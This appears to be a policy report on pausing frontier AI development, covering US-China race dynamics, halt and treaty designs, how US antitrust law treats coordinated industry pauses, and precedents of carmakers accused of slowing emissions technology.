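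This objection shows that Amodei's argument lacks an estimate of how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with an AI catastrophe. Suppose a six-month halt would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points but raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 30. The halt is then worthwhile unless a Chinese lead would be more than one-sixth as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to mean lost sales will accept the halt, but someone who expects military domination may not. Neither Amodei nor the administration has offered an estimate that would settle the question, and Bauschard's doubts don't show that the harm would be small.

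Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), arguing that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. People who favor racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a government that is about to lose has a strong reason to sabotage the winner or go to war first. Bauschard makes a similar point about Taiwan, citing a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned Beijing might act against the island if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Katzke and Futerman add that racing leaves less time to learn to control the technology, and that the winning government or company would gain enough power to threaten democracy at home.

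According to one argument, the two countries are in something like an assurance game. That argument is persuasive to someone who holds both of its assumptions, but less so to a government that expects ordinary commercial and military gains from AI and thinks the danger of losing control is exaggerated. Such a government is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and Trump's statements in September suggest that the White House's view was closer to that government's.

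### Chinese answers to the proposals

Beijing's public response was hostile. On the day of Trump's post, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. Stan reports that the commerce ministry described Amodei's essay as further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI", although the essay was written by a company executive, not the government.

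The state-owned *Global Times* also gathered comments from Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who writes about telecommunications policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while asking Washington to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Xiang's objection is serious. A freeze would keep China behind, so China would want something in return for joining, and better chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer. Amodei's plan rules out selling them because they would speed up China's progress, and the United States would then lose more of its lead in any later halt. But this leaves American negotiators with little to offer except American restraint.

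Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a response from Shanghai to Anthropic's June essay, accepts that any workable pause would need both the United States and China. It doubts that one is possible, because companies can train inside private data centers, military work is increasingly secret, and models may pass through several generations before negotiators finish a treaty. It also argues that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers could keep developing AI. That argument is weaker for a halt limited to frontier training, because few of them could afford such training.

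Chinese leaders have been more willing to talk about safety than to slow down. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models. Triolo added that the two countries had not yet agreed on basics such as which models to test and how.

The visit ended on September 25 with an agreement to hold such a dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official Chinese notice, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), doesn't mention the speed of development. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay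 "under human control" while Trump intended to leave American regulation "exactly where it is".

On November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that superintelligence would be a main topic with China at that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that Bessent hoped to build the warning channel and compare methods of testing models. Six days later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning channel is useful in a crisis, but neither government can use it to verify that the other has stopped training.

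### Halts designed around a foreign rival

**The United States can keep a halt short enough to preserve its lead without asking China for anything.** The government would pick a length that leaves American companies ahead even if its estimates are somewhat wrong. If their lead is four to nine months and Chinese companies advance at between half and all of the Americans' pre-halt pace, the Chinese companies could catch up in anywhere from 4 to 18 months. A cautious government would therefore choose three months or less. It could then test the newest Chinese models every few weeks and extend the halt if they were progressing slowly.

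Slowing down also uses up the lead. American companies working at half speed would lose half a month of their lead each month to a rival that advances independently, so a seven-month lead would last 14 months. They would still gain only seven extra months for safety research, the same as from a full stop. That is less than the year or two Amodei hoped for, and the lead alone is unlikely to provide more unless Chinese progress depends heavily on copying.

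A halt could be written to lapse unless foreign developers match it. Congress put a similar clause in a 1992 law, which banned American nuclear tests after September 1996 but lifted the ban if another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and the United States did not resume testing in response. AI companies probably would resume training if a halt lapsed, because each would expect its rivals to start as soon as the law allowed it.

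If the order expires after three months without a Chinese halt, the companies lose at most three months of their lead to an independent follower, which should make them more willing to obey. The expiry also gives China a reason to join, since American restraint ends if China doesn't. The weakness is that a Chinese halt would be hard to verify. Seismometers on other continents can detect a nuclear test, but nobody has an equivalent for a training run.

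The outcome therefore depends largely on what the law presumes when the evidence is unclear. If the halt ends unless the president certifies that China has stopped, it will usually end on schedule. If it continues unless the president finds that China is cheating, China could benefit from training in secret. American companies would also have a strong incentive to report suspicious activity in China, whether or not the reports were sound.

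**A treaty with thresholds agreed in advance.** Governments could sign a treaty now and stop development only if AI reached a level of danger they had defined together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a version of this. Training above a set amount of computing would require strict oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if audits revealed unacceptable risks. A government might find this easier to sign than an immediate halt, because it gives up nothing unless the danger appears. Governments that disagree about how likely the danger is can still sign, each expecting to be proved right.

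It is hard to decide which countries must stop when one crosses the threshold, because the leader will probably cross it months before the follower. If each country must stop only when its own models cross, the Americans wait while China catches up. If one country's crossing stops everyone, the Americans keep their seven-month lead for as long as the halt lasts, and China has little reason to sign. The treaty could let followers continue up to the threshold in exchange for inspections that begin well before anyone reaches it. China could then draw level with the United States at the threshold, and the United States would learn early what China was training.

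Such a treaty also depends on both governments trusting the same tests, since otherwise either could dispute a result that required it to stop. Bessent's proposal to compare testing methods is a small step toward agreeing on tests.

### Allies and training abroad

Countries other than China are also outside the reach of an American order. According to Epoch AI's figures, roughly 18% of the world's AI computing capacity is outside both the United States and China. Chinese companies have come within months of the frontier with about 10%, so 18% is easily enough to support a frontier developer. A halt that left out friendly countries would exempt more computing capacity than China has.

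American companies could use that gap themselves. An order that banned training runs "in the United States" would let them rent a data center in Norway or the Gulf and direct the run from San Francisco. The order would have to bind the company wherever the chips are and also cover its foreign subsidiaries, which are usually separate companies in law. American sanctions on Iran offer a precedent, since a parent company can be penalized for the actions of foreign subsidiaries it controls. Treasury rules on investment in Chinese technology similarly require American companies to restrain the foreign entities they control.

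A complete move abroad would be harder to stop, but it would be slow. A large data center takes a year or more to build, so relocating is a poor way to escape a six-month halt, though it is more plausible if the halt has no end date. The government could require an export license to send a model's weights abroad, much as the Commerce Department treated access to Fable 5. But researchers could still resign and join a foreign start-up.

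Allied governments could close most of these gaps by adopting the same halt. Google DeepMind is based in Britain, and Mistral, an open-weight developer, is based in France. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines used to print the most advanced ones. These governments would probably want a say in when the halt began and ended. An ally might also hesitate if the halt locked in American companies' advantage over its own, a milder version of China's complaint.

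### Real worry or convenient excuse?

A company can cite China because it fears a Chinese lead or because it would rather not stop. These motives lead to different positions on particular orders. Fear of falling behind is a reason to keep a halt short, but little reason to resist a three-week order to fix a dangerous model. A company that is sincere should be able to say how long a halt it would accept given the current lead over China, and to accept a longer one if that lead grows. It should also support measures that protect the lead or slow Chinese rivals, such as improving security and cutting off customers who distill its models, even when these cost it money.

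Anthropic does fairly well by this standard. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, it called for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and it delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks without waiting for China. But both proposals would also handicap its competitors. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that Amodei's essay was "self-serving", an attempt to keep a vanishing lead in the market. The Fudan analysis notes that Anthropic called for a pause three days after filing to go public. Its offer to join a global freeze also requires nothing of it while no such freeze is in prospect, so the six-week delay is better evidence of its motives.

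Nvidia is badly placed to argue that a halt would endanger the American lead, because it wants to sell China better chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who opposed Amodei's slowdown, had called American chip controls on China a failure in 2025.

When a company cites foreign competition to resist a halt order, the regulator can assess the argument without judging the company's motives. It can ask which foreign model is close, by what measure, and how many months of its lead the company would lose. If the company would lose one month of a seven-month lead, the regulator can keep the order in place. If the halt has no end date and the best Chinese model is two months behind, the company has a good case, and the regulator should shorten the order or seek a matching halt abroad.

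## When would an agreement to pause break US antitrust law?

Frontier developers could agree among themselves to stop, without a government order. A court would judge their agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law of 1890 that bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts read this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints of competition, because taken literally it would outlaw most business contracts. Even a company that promises its chips to one customer can't sell those chips to another.

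A judge would ask whether the companies had agreed to pause, and whether the agreement was of a kind that courts condemn without hearing a defense. If it was not of that kind, the judge would weigh its effects on competition. No US court has yet ruled on an AI pause, so lawyers have to reason from cases in other fields, including telephone service, college football and dentistry.

### Have the companies agreed?

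A company that decides by itself to stop doesn't violate section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. OpenAI's brief stop in July 2026 appears to have been such a decision, as was Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run. Even the consumers who sued four AI companies in September accept that each may slow down individually, as Huamani reports.

Watching a competitor and copying it is also lawful. Two gas stations on the same corner can match each other's prices for years without agreeing to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued the large regional telephone companies, which had all stayed out of one another's territories after Congress opened local service to competition. The Supreme Court ended the suit before the customers could demand any internal documents, because the complaint described parallel conduct that each company could have chosen for its own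 reasons. The customers had cited a chief executive who told a newspaper that invading a neighbor's territory might earn a quick dollar but wouldn't be right. The Court did not find this persuasive, noting that he had also called the business model unworkable.

If Google stopped training a month after Anthropic because Anthropic's reasons had persuaded it, *Twombly* would probably protect them both. It would be riskier for a company to stop only if its rivals did. That condition implies that stopping alone would be against the company's interests, and courts treat acting against one's own interests as a sign of agreement.

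In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among eight film distributors without proof that they had discussed it with one another. The manager of a Texas cinema chain had written to the distributors, listing all eight on each letter, and asked them to impose certain restrictions on cheaper cinemas. They largely did. The Court held that this was enough, because each distributor knew that the others had received the same request and each risked losing business if it acted alone. An AI developer that publicly offers to stop if its rivals do, and then stops in the same week as they do, would create similar evidence.

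An offer to a competitor can be illegal even if the competitor doesn't accept it. In 1982, the president of American Airlines telephoned the head of Braniff, told him to raise his fares by 20%, and promised to raise his own the next morning. The head of Braniff recorded the call but didn't agree. Section 1 requires an agreement, so the government sued for attempted monopolization instead, and an appeals court let the case proceed.

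The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also pursue invitations to collude under its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition". An invitation can be public. In 2006, the FTC settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose executives had told investors on a conference call the prices at which they would end a price war with their only rival. Because Valassis settled, no court tested the FTC's theory. But the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit rely on a related idea, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

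The wording of a public statement therefore matters a good deal. A company that says "We think AI is moving too fast and will delay our next model" is announcing its own decision, while one that says "We will stop on March 1 if OpenAI and Google do" is offering rivals terms they can accept by stopping.

One company's promise can also become an agreement when the company carries it out. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this to the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide to stop on its own, but the rival would presumably have to consent to being helped, and the charter says OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". Those agreements could violate section 1, although Felstead cautions that this would depend on facts nobody has yet.

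### Why courts usually condemn limits on output

If the companies did agree, the court next decides how closely to examine the agreement. Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements without hearing any justification. They apply it to competitors who agree to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, which means making, developing or selling less than they otherwise would. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake half as much bread, a judge doesn't need to study the bread market to know that customers will suffer. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

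The choice between these tests often decides the case. The law professor Michael Carrier studied rule-of-reason cases that courts decided between 1999 and 2009 and found that plaintiffs lost nearly all of them, usually because they couldn't show that the agreement had harmed competition. (Plaintiffs might find it easier to show harm from a pause that covered all the leading developers.)

A pause looks like an output restriction, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop products they would otherwise make. In the leading case, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the association that runs American college sports had limited how many football games each college could show on television and threatened to punish colleges that made their own deals. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output outright because they are so likely to harm competition.

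Yet the Court didn't apply the per se rule to the association. Colleges can't play football against each other without agreeing on the size of the field and the number of players, so some cooperation between competitors is essential for the product to exist. The Court judged the television limits under the rule of reason and still struck them down. The trial court had found that the limits raised the price of television rights and that colleges would have shown many more games without them.

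AI developers would struggle to use the football exception, since they already build models without any agreement about when to stop. Felstead's 2025 paper cites the football case to suggest that a court might also avoid the per se rule if judges lacked experience with an arrangement. But the U.S. Supreme Court said that its decision in that case did not rest on inexperience. It explained in a footnote that inexperience is a reason not to extend the per se rule to new practices, but that limits on price and output are generally suspect in any industry. The novelty of an AI pause would therefore help only if the companies could persuade the judge that it wasn't an ordinary output restriction.

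The companies could argue that a pause on training wouldn't reduce output, because existing models would stay on sale and the chips freed from training could serve more customers. This argument has some merit, but customers also pay for improvement, and someone who subscribes expecting a better model is worse off if the companies agree not to build it. Felstead's definition of output restrictions includes agreements to limit development.

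A stronger approach is to make the pause a small part of a larger project that benefits customers. Suppose two developers jointly test their newest models for the ability to help make biological weapons, and agree not to release either model during the three weeks of testing. The delay serves the testing and ends with it, which makes it what lawyers call an "ancillary" restraint, and a judge would have reason to weigh the whole project. An agreement that only stops training for six months is a "naked" restraint, the kind the per se rule is aimed at.

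The companies could also present the pause as a safety standard. An industry that sets a standard for electric plugs is also agreeing not to make plugs that fail it, but courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of such agreements instead of condemning them outright. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court explained that safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested companies from rigging them. The Court let stand a verdict against Allied Tube, which had joined other makers of steel pipe in packing a standards meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. A pause that begins when a model fails a published test and ends when the model passes resembles a safety standard much more than one that begins because several chief executives are worried.

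State attorneys general, who can bring their own antitrust cases, seem open to such arguments. According to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, they want courts to apply the rule of reason to collaborations that are necessary for a purpose that benefits competition and don't consist solely of naked restraints. They also oppose exceptions for particular industries, so AI developers would have to meet the same conditions as everyone else.

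### Engineers who said competition was dangerous

Even a judge who agreed to weigh the pause might refuse to consider its main purpose, because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who worked on buildings, bridges and factories. From 1964, its code of ethics forbade them to quote a price until the client had chosen an engineer. If a client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer was supposed to withdraw. The government sued in 1972.

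The society replied that price competition would endanger the public, because engineers who had to underbid one another would offer unrealistically low prices and then do inferior work to stay within them. The trial court refused to examine whether this was true, and the Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the trial court should have examined it.

The Supreme Court held that the trial court was right not to look into the society's defense. Under the rule of reason, a judge may consider only how an agreement affects competition, not every reasonable argument for it. Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public when it passed the Sherman Act, and the Court called the society's defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

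The Court accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products. But cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people, so exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that thinks it is unsuited to competition should ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers had done.

The safety argument also hurt the society's case. A ban on bidding could prevent careless engineering only by keeping prices from falling, so when the society explained how the ban protected the public, it admitted that the ban affected prices. AI developers would have the same problem, because an agreed pause reduces danger by stopping them from building stronger models that customers could otherwise have bought.

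The decision left some room for safety. A client could still choose an engineer on quality alone, and an individual engineer could decline to discuss prices before understanding the job. The society could also ask the trial court to approve a narrower rule aimed at deceptively low bids. According to a footnote, courts had upheld some marketing restrictions related to product safety if they didn't harm competition and were secondary to the seller's aim of protecting the public or avoiding liability. For AI developers, a narrower rule might be a promise to run the same safety tests before every release, with each company free to decide what to train and when.

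### Is a catastrophe different?

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the company that caused it.

The court in the engineers' case reasoned that competition improves safety as well as price, because buyers can choose among offers. A city that wants a safer bridge can pay for a better engineer. But a hospital that buys from the most careful AI developer isn't protected if a careless developer's model causes a catastrophe. No single company can sell that protection, so competition won't supply it.

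This is sound economics but hard to reconcile with the precedent. A pedestrian on a badly designed bridge has no contract with the engineer either, and the Court still refused to make an exception. It also wrote that, even if competition sometimes has bad results, judges may not ask whether it is good or bad. To uphold a pause on safety grounds, a judge would have to say that a large enough danger changes the rule, and nothing in the opinion indicates how large the danger must be.

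The companies could instead argue that safety benefits competition. A catastrophe might destroy the market for AI, or at least the public's willingness to use it, so a pause now could mean more competition and better products later. The football association had similarly argued that its television limits kept college teams evenly matched. The appeals court rejected this as a claim that "competition will destroy the market". The Supreme Court was more sympathetic to the aim of evenly matched teams, but found that the television limits did little to achieve it. AI developers would likewise have to prove that the pause worked, which would require convincing a court of how likely a catastrophe was with and without it.

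Later cases have mostly confirmed the engineers' decision. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether treatments were necessary. The dentists said that insurers would misread the X-rays and patients would get worse care. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason but found a violation without an elaborate study of the market. It rejected the argument about patients' health on the same ground as in the engineers' case, and added that the facts didn't support it. AI developers may therefore gain little by escaping the per se rule, because a court can condemn an agreement quickly under the rule of reason too.

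*California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) is more helpful to them. A dentists' association had restricted how its members advertised discounts and quality, and the FTC condemned the restrictions after only a "quick look", a shortened review for agreements whose harm is obvious. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the restrictions needed a fuller review. Patients can't easily judge dental work, so limits on misleading advertising might have improved competition. Customers can't easily judge the safety of an AI model either. That is a good argument for an agreement to publish test results in the same format, but a weak one for a halt to training, which gives customers no new information.

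In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the college sports association defended its limits on education-related benefits for athletes partly by appealing to the social value of amateur sport. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to give it special treatment and repeated that such arguments belong in Congress. It also restated the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendant must then identify a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can respond by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. In a case about a six-month halt on training, the plaintiff's lawyers would suggest joint testing or a short delay before release, and the companies would have to explain why neither was enough.

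In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), one appeals court was more willing to consider social benefits. Several elite universities had agreed to offer the same financial aid to students whom more than one of them admitted, so that their money would go to students who needed it. The court told the trial judge to take the social benefits of this agreement seriously, although it linked them to wider choice for students who couldn't otherwise afford to attend. *Alston* makes that approach harder to rely on. None of these cases involved a danger like the one AI developers describe, and a judge who believed that a pause had prevented mass deaths might well find a way to uphold it. But a company would have to sign the agreement long before it knew which judge would hear the case.

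### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The companies' legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes the most detailed design. If one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, several companies stop training and releasing similar models, limit access to those already on sale, and withhold related research. The safety threshold for resuming could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

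Suppose a Google model proves able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Under the agreement, OpenAI would then have to stop training a similar model, even though its own model hadn't failed any test. This requirement makes the agreement useful, because a similar model may have the same ability. But it also creates most of the legal risk, because Google's test result would reduce OpenAI's output under a rule both companies had accepted.

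Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | Who has promised what | Who checks | Who allows work to resume | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody has promised anything | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | The other developers | The developers together | High, possibly illegal per se |
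| Mutual auditor | Each developer promises the same auditor to pause | The auditor | The auditor | Intermediate and uncertain |
| Legal requirement | Nobody needs to, because the law requires a pause | A regulator | The regulator | None for obeying the law |

**Voluntary pausing** carries little antitrust risk because there is no agreement. To keep the risk low, Alaga and Schuett suggest that a developer could announce a dangerous finding without mentioning its plans to pause or encouraging others to pause. However, this makes the announcement less useful to a rival that wants to know whether it would be pausing alone.

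**A pausing agreement** is a contract among developers to hire an outside tester, report failed tests to one another, and pay penalties for any breach. Felstead thinks a court could well see this as a naked output restriction. Letting the developers vote on when to resume would increase the antitrust risk, because competitors would be deciding together when new products could reach the market.

Alaga and Schuett also suggest that each developer could sign separately with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They imagine this would avoid the antitrust problem, though they say they aren't antitrust experts. It probably wouldn't, because the engineers' society and the college sports association were also membership bodies, and the Supreme Court treated their rules as agreements among their competing members.

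**A mutual auditor** would test each developer's models under a separate contract, tell all the developers to stop if one model failed, and decide when they could resume. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement. If the auditor is independent and has no discretion over the results, the companies have at least a plausible argument that the rule of reason applies. But each developer has still accepted that a rival's failure will stop its own work.

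A court can find a single conspiracy even when companies sign separate contracts. In the 1990s, the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded leading toy makers, one at a time, to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Several agreed on condition that their competitors would do the same. In 2000, an appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another through the retailer. AI developers would probably set a similar condition before signing with an auditor. Toys "R" Us wanted to weaken its own competitors. An AI auditor would be in a better position, but only if it had no stake in the competition between developers.

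That independence matters because developers could abuse any of the private versions. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, and that one falling behind might trigger one to catch up. A plaintiff's lawyer would look for evidence of either motive.

**A legal requirement** would remove the antitrust problem for companies that merely did what the law told them to do.

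### The features that make a pause hold

Felstead points out that commitment, notice, verification and penalties make companies more likely to keep to any private pause, but they also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

In the assurance game described earlier, a company stops only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will stop. Suppose it starts out 40% sure. A written promise from the rival might raise that to 50%, adding regular inspections might raise it to 65%, and adding a large penalty for cheating might raise it to 80%. (The percentages are invented.) The company would then stop, but these measures could raise antitrust concerns because they involve a signed contract between competitors, inspection reports shared among them, and fines for making too much of a product.

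Courts have used this sort of evidence. The trial court in the football case called the television plan a "classic cartel", partly because the association had ways of punishing colleges that exceeded their quotas. In the engineers' case, the trial court found that the society and its members had policed the ban on bidding by contacting engineers and their clients. The society claimed that it had never enforced the ban, but it didn't successfully challenge the finding.

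The conflict is less severe for verification than for penalties. METR publishes its findings about Anthropic, so if it confirmed that Anthropic had paused, OpenAI would find out when the public did, without any private exchange between the two companies. Anthropic would also have a reason to allow such reports even if no rival stopped, since they may reassure customers and regulators. A penalty payable to competitors is much harder to explain except as part of an agreement.

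Companies might therefore partly achieve a joint pause through separate decisions and public inspections. Each would stop for a short time, let outsiders confirm it, and then decide on its own whether to extend the pause. But one company would have to stop first with no assurance that the others would follow, and any company could restart whenever it liked. This arrangement might hold for a few weeks, but probably not for six months if one company thought it could win the race by training in secret.

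### Who can sue

The Justice Department and the FTC can both bring civil antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. For a criminal violation of section 1, a company can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. Prosecutors normally bring criminal charges only for secret price-fixing and similar schemes, so they would be unlikely to charge companies that openly announced a pause for safety reasons, though the risk may still worry executives.

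Neither agency has encouraged the companies to take the risk. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but didn't want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, later questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to let them agree to limit development.

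Even if a friendlier administration chose not to sue, others could. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents or under their own states' antitrust laws. Private plaintiffs, such as subscribers and business customers, can ask a court to stop the agreement and can recover treble damages, which are three times what they lost. They generally have four years to sue, so a company that paused in 2027 could still face new lawsuits in 2031, under a different president.

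If a six-month pause left ten million subscribers paying $2 a month more than their outdated models were worth, each would lose $12, for a total of $120 million. The companies would owe triple that, $360 million, plus the plaintiffs' legal fees. The plaintiffs could collect the whole amount from any one of the companies, which would have no right under federal antitrust law to make the others pay their share. Plaintiffs would find it hard to prove what a model that nobody built would have been worth. But business customers spend much more than individual subscribers and could bring their own claims.

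### Why a company's lawyers may refuse anyway

A general counsel could advise against a pause without believing it is illegal. Felstead describes the practical question as whether the company wants to spend years in litigation, with class actions and state cases following the first suit. A company that stopped on its own could hope to have a case dismissed at the start, as happened in *Twombly*, where the telephone companies' customers couldn't show that the companies had an agreement. If the company had signed a pausing agreement, it would already have admitted that fact. The case would then probably depend on economic evidence, and the plaintiffs' lawyers would read years of internal messages about competitors.

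The lawyer's incentives also favor refusal. A lawyer who approves joining a pause will be blamed if the company loses a lawsuit over it, but nobody will blame the legal department if the company stays out and the danger grows slightly. Even asking for permission carries some risk, since the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they had a problem.

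Some evidence suggests that such caution already prevents much milder cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, about Chinese companies' distillation of American models. He said the Forum's members were wary of even discussing how to detect it, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". They presumably all want to stop the copying, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain their silence. Lawyers who are nervous about such a discussion will be far more nervous about a contract to stop training.

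The same article reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason the companies don't cooperate more. This is weaker evidence, because antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not help its rivals. The article was written by people who helped develop a bill to protect such cooperation and so have a reason to emphasize the problem, though it acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries also play a part.

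Some AI companies have cooperated regardless. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and in September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption before working with rivals on safety. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably right for shared tests and warnings about dangerous capabilities, which don't require anyone to produce less.

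A coordinated slowdown is a harder case, and lawyers haven't settled how to treat it. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. With no ruling to rely on, a general counsel who has to decide before next month's training run will usually find it easier to reject the agreement.

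## What has happened to companies accused of agreeing to slow a technology?

Antitrust authorities in the United States and Europe have investigated carmakers three times over agreements on how clean their cars would be. In September 2026, subscribers to AI services similarly accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

### The American smog case

In January 1969, the US government sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls for cars. Time reported that the government also listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators but didn't sue them. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader writes in *Smelly Business* that the government had considered criminal charges and decided against them.

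The carmakers had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on pollution controls. According to the government, they had also agreed to install new devices only on a common date, and repeatedly tried to push that date back. In early 1964, for example, they allegedly agreed to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That summer the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

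Cleaner exhaust did little to sell cars in the 1960s, because everyone in the city benefited, not just the buyer. A carmaker that wanted to delay pollution controls mainly had to fear that a rival would prove a device worked, since regulators could then require one on every car. An agreement among carmakers to introduce the devices at the same time removed that threat.

The companies denied any conspiracy and said that sharing patents gave every manufacturer quick access to each advance. They could also point out that the federal government had encouraged them to work together. Their argument about patents was reasonable but incomplete, because sharing every invention also reduces the reward for being first.

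The Justice Department settled the case through a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce, so no court decided who was right. The decree took effect on October 29, 1969. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), a case summary from the Environmental Law Reporter, describes two of the main terms. The companies could no longer share confidential information about emission controls or conspire to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. A similar decree against AI developers would prohibit much of what they have been discussing since September.

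Other victims of smog had wanted a trial because, if the government won, they could have used the judgment as evidence in their own lawsuits. Federal law doesn't let plaintiffs use a consent decree that way if the companies sign it before anyone testifies. New York City challenged the settlement, and in *City of New York v. United States* (1970) the Supreme Court left it in place.

The later lawsuits went badly for the plaintiffs. Fifteen states asked the Supreme Court to hear their claims directly, in *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), but the Court sent them to the lower courts. An appeals court ruled in 1973 that farmers whose crops had suffered from smog couldn't recover antitrust damages, because the alleged conspiracy was aimed at the market for pollution controls and not at farming. In November 1973, a federal court in California decided *In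 re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, in which other plaintiffs wanted the companies to be made to clean up cars already on the road. These plaintiffs conceded that they weren't trying to prove any specific delay, and the judge ruled against them because he regarded the case as a pollution dispute presented as an antitrust claim.

### German diesel cars and EU law

In July 2021, the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million for agreeing to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had told the Commission about the cartel.

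Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs. Carmakers can remove most of them by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more fluid can make the exhaust cleaner, but it requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, the companies' engineers met regularly and agreed on tank sizes, the distance a car should travel between refills, and its average fluid use. Each company therefore knew that the others wouldn't try to clean exhaust much better than the law required.

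The Commission objected that the companies had the technology to cut emissions by more than the law required and had agreed not to compete over it. It did not accuse them of agreeing to break emissions law.

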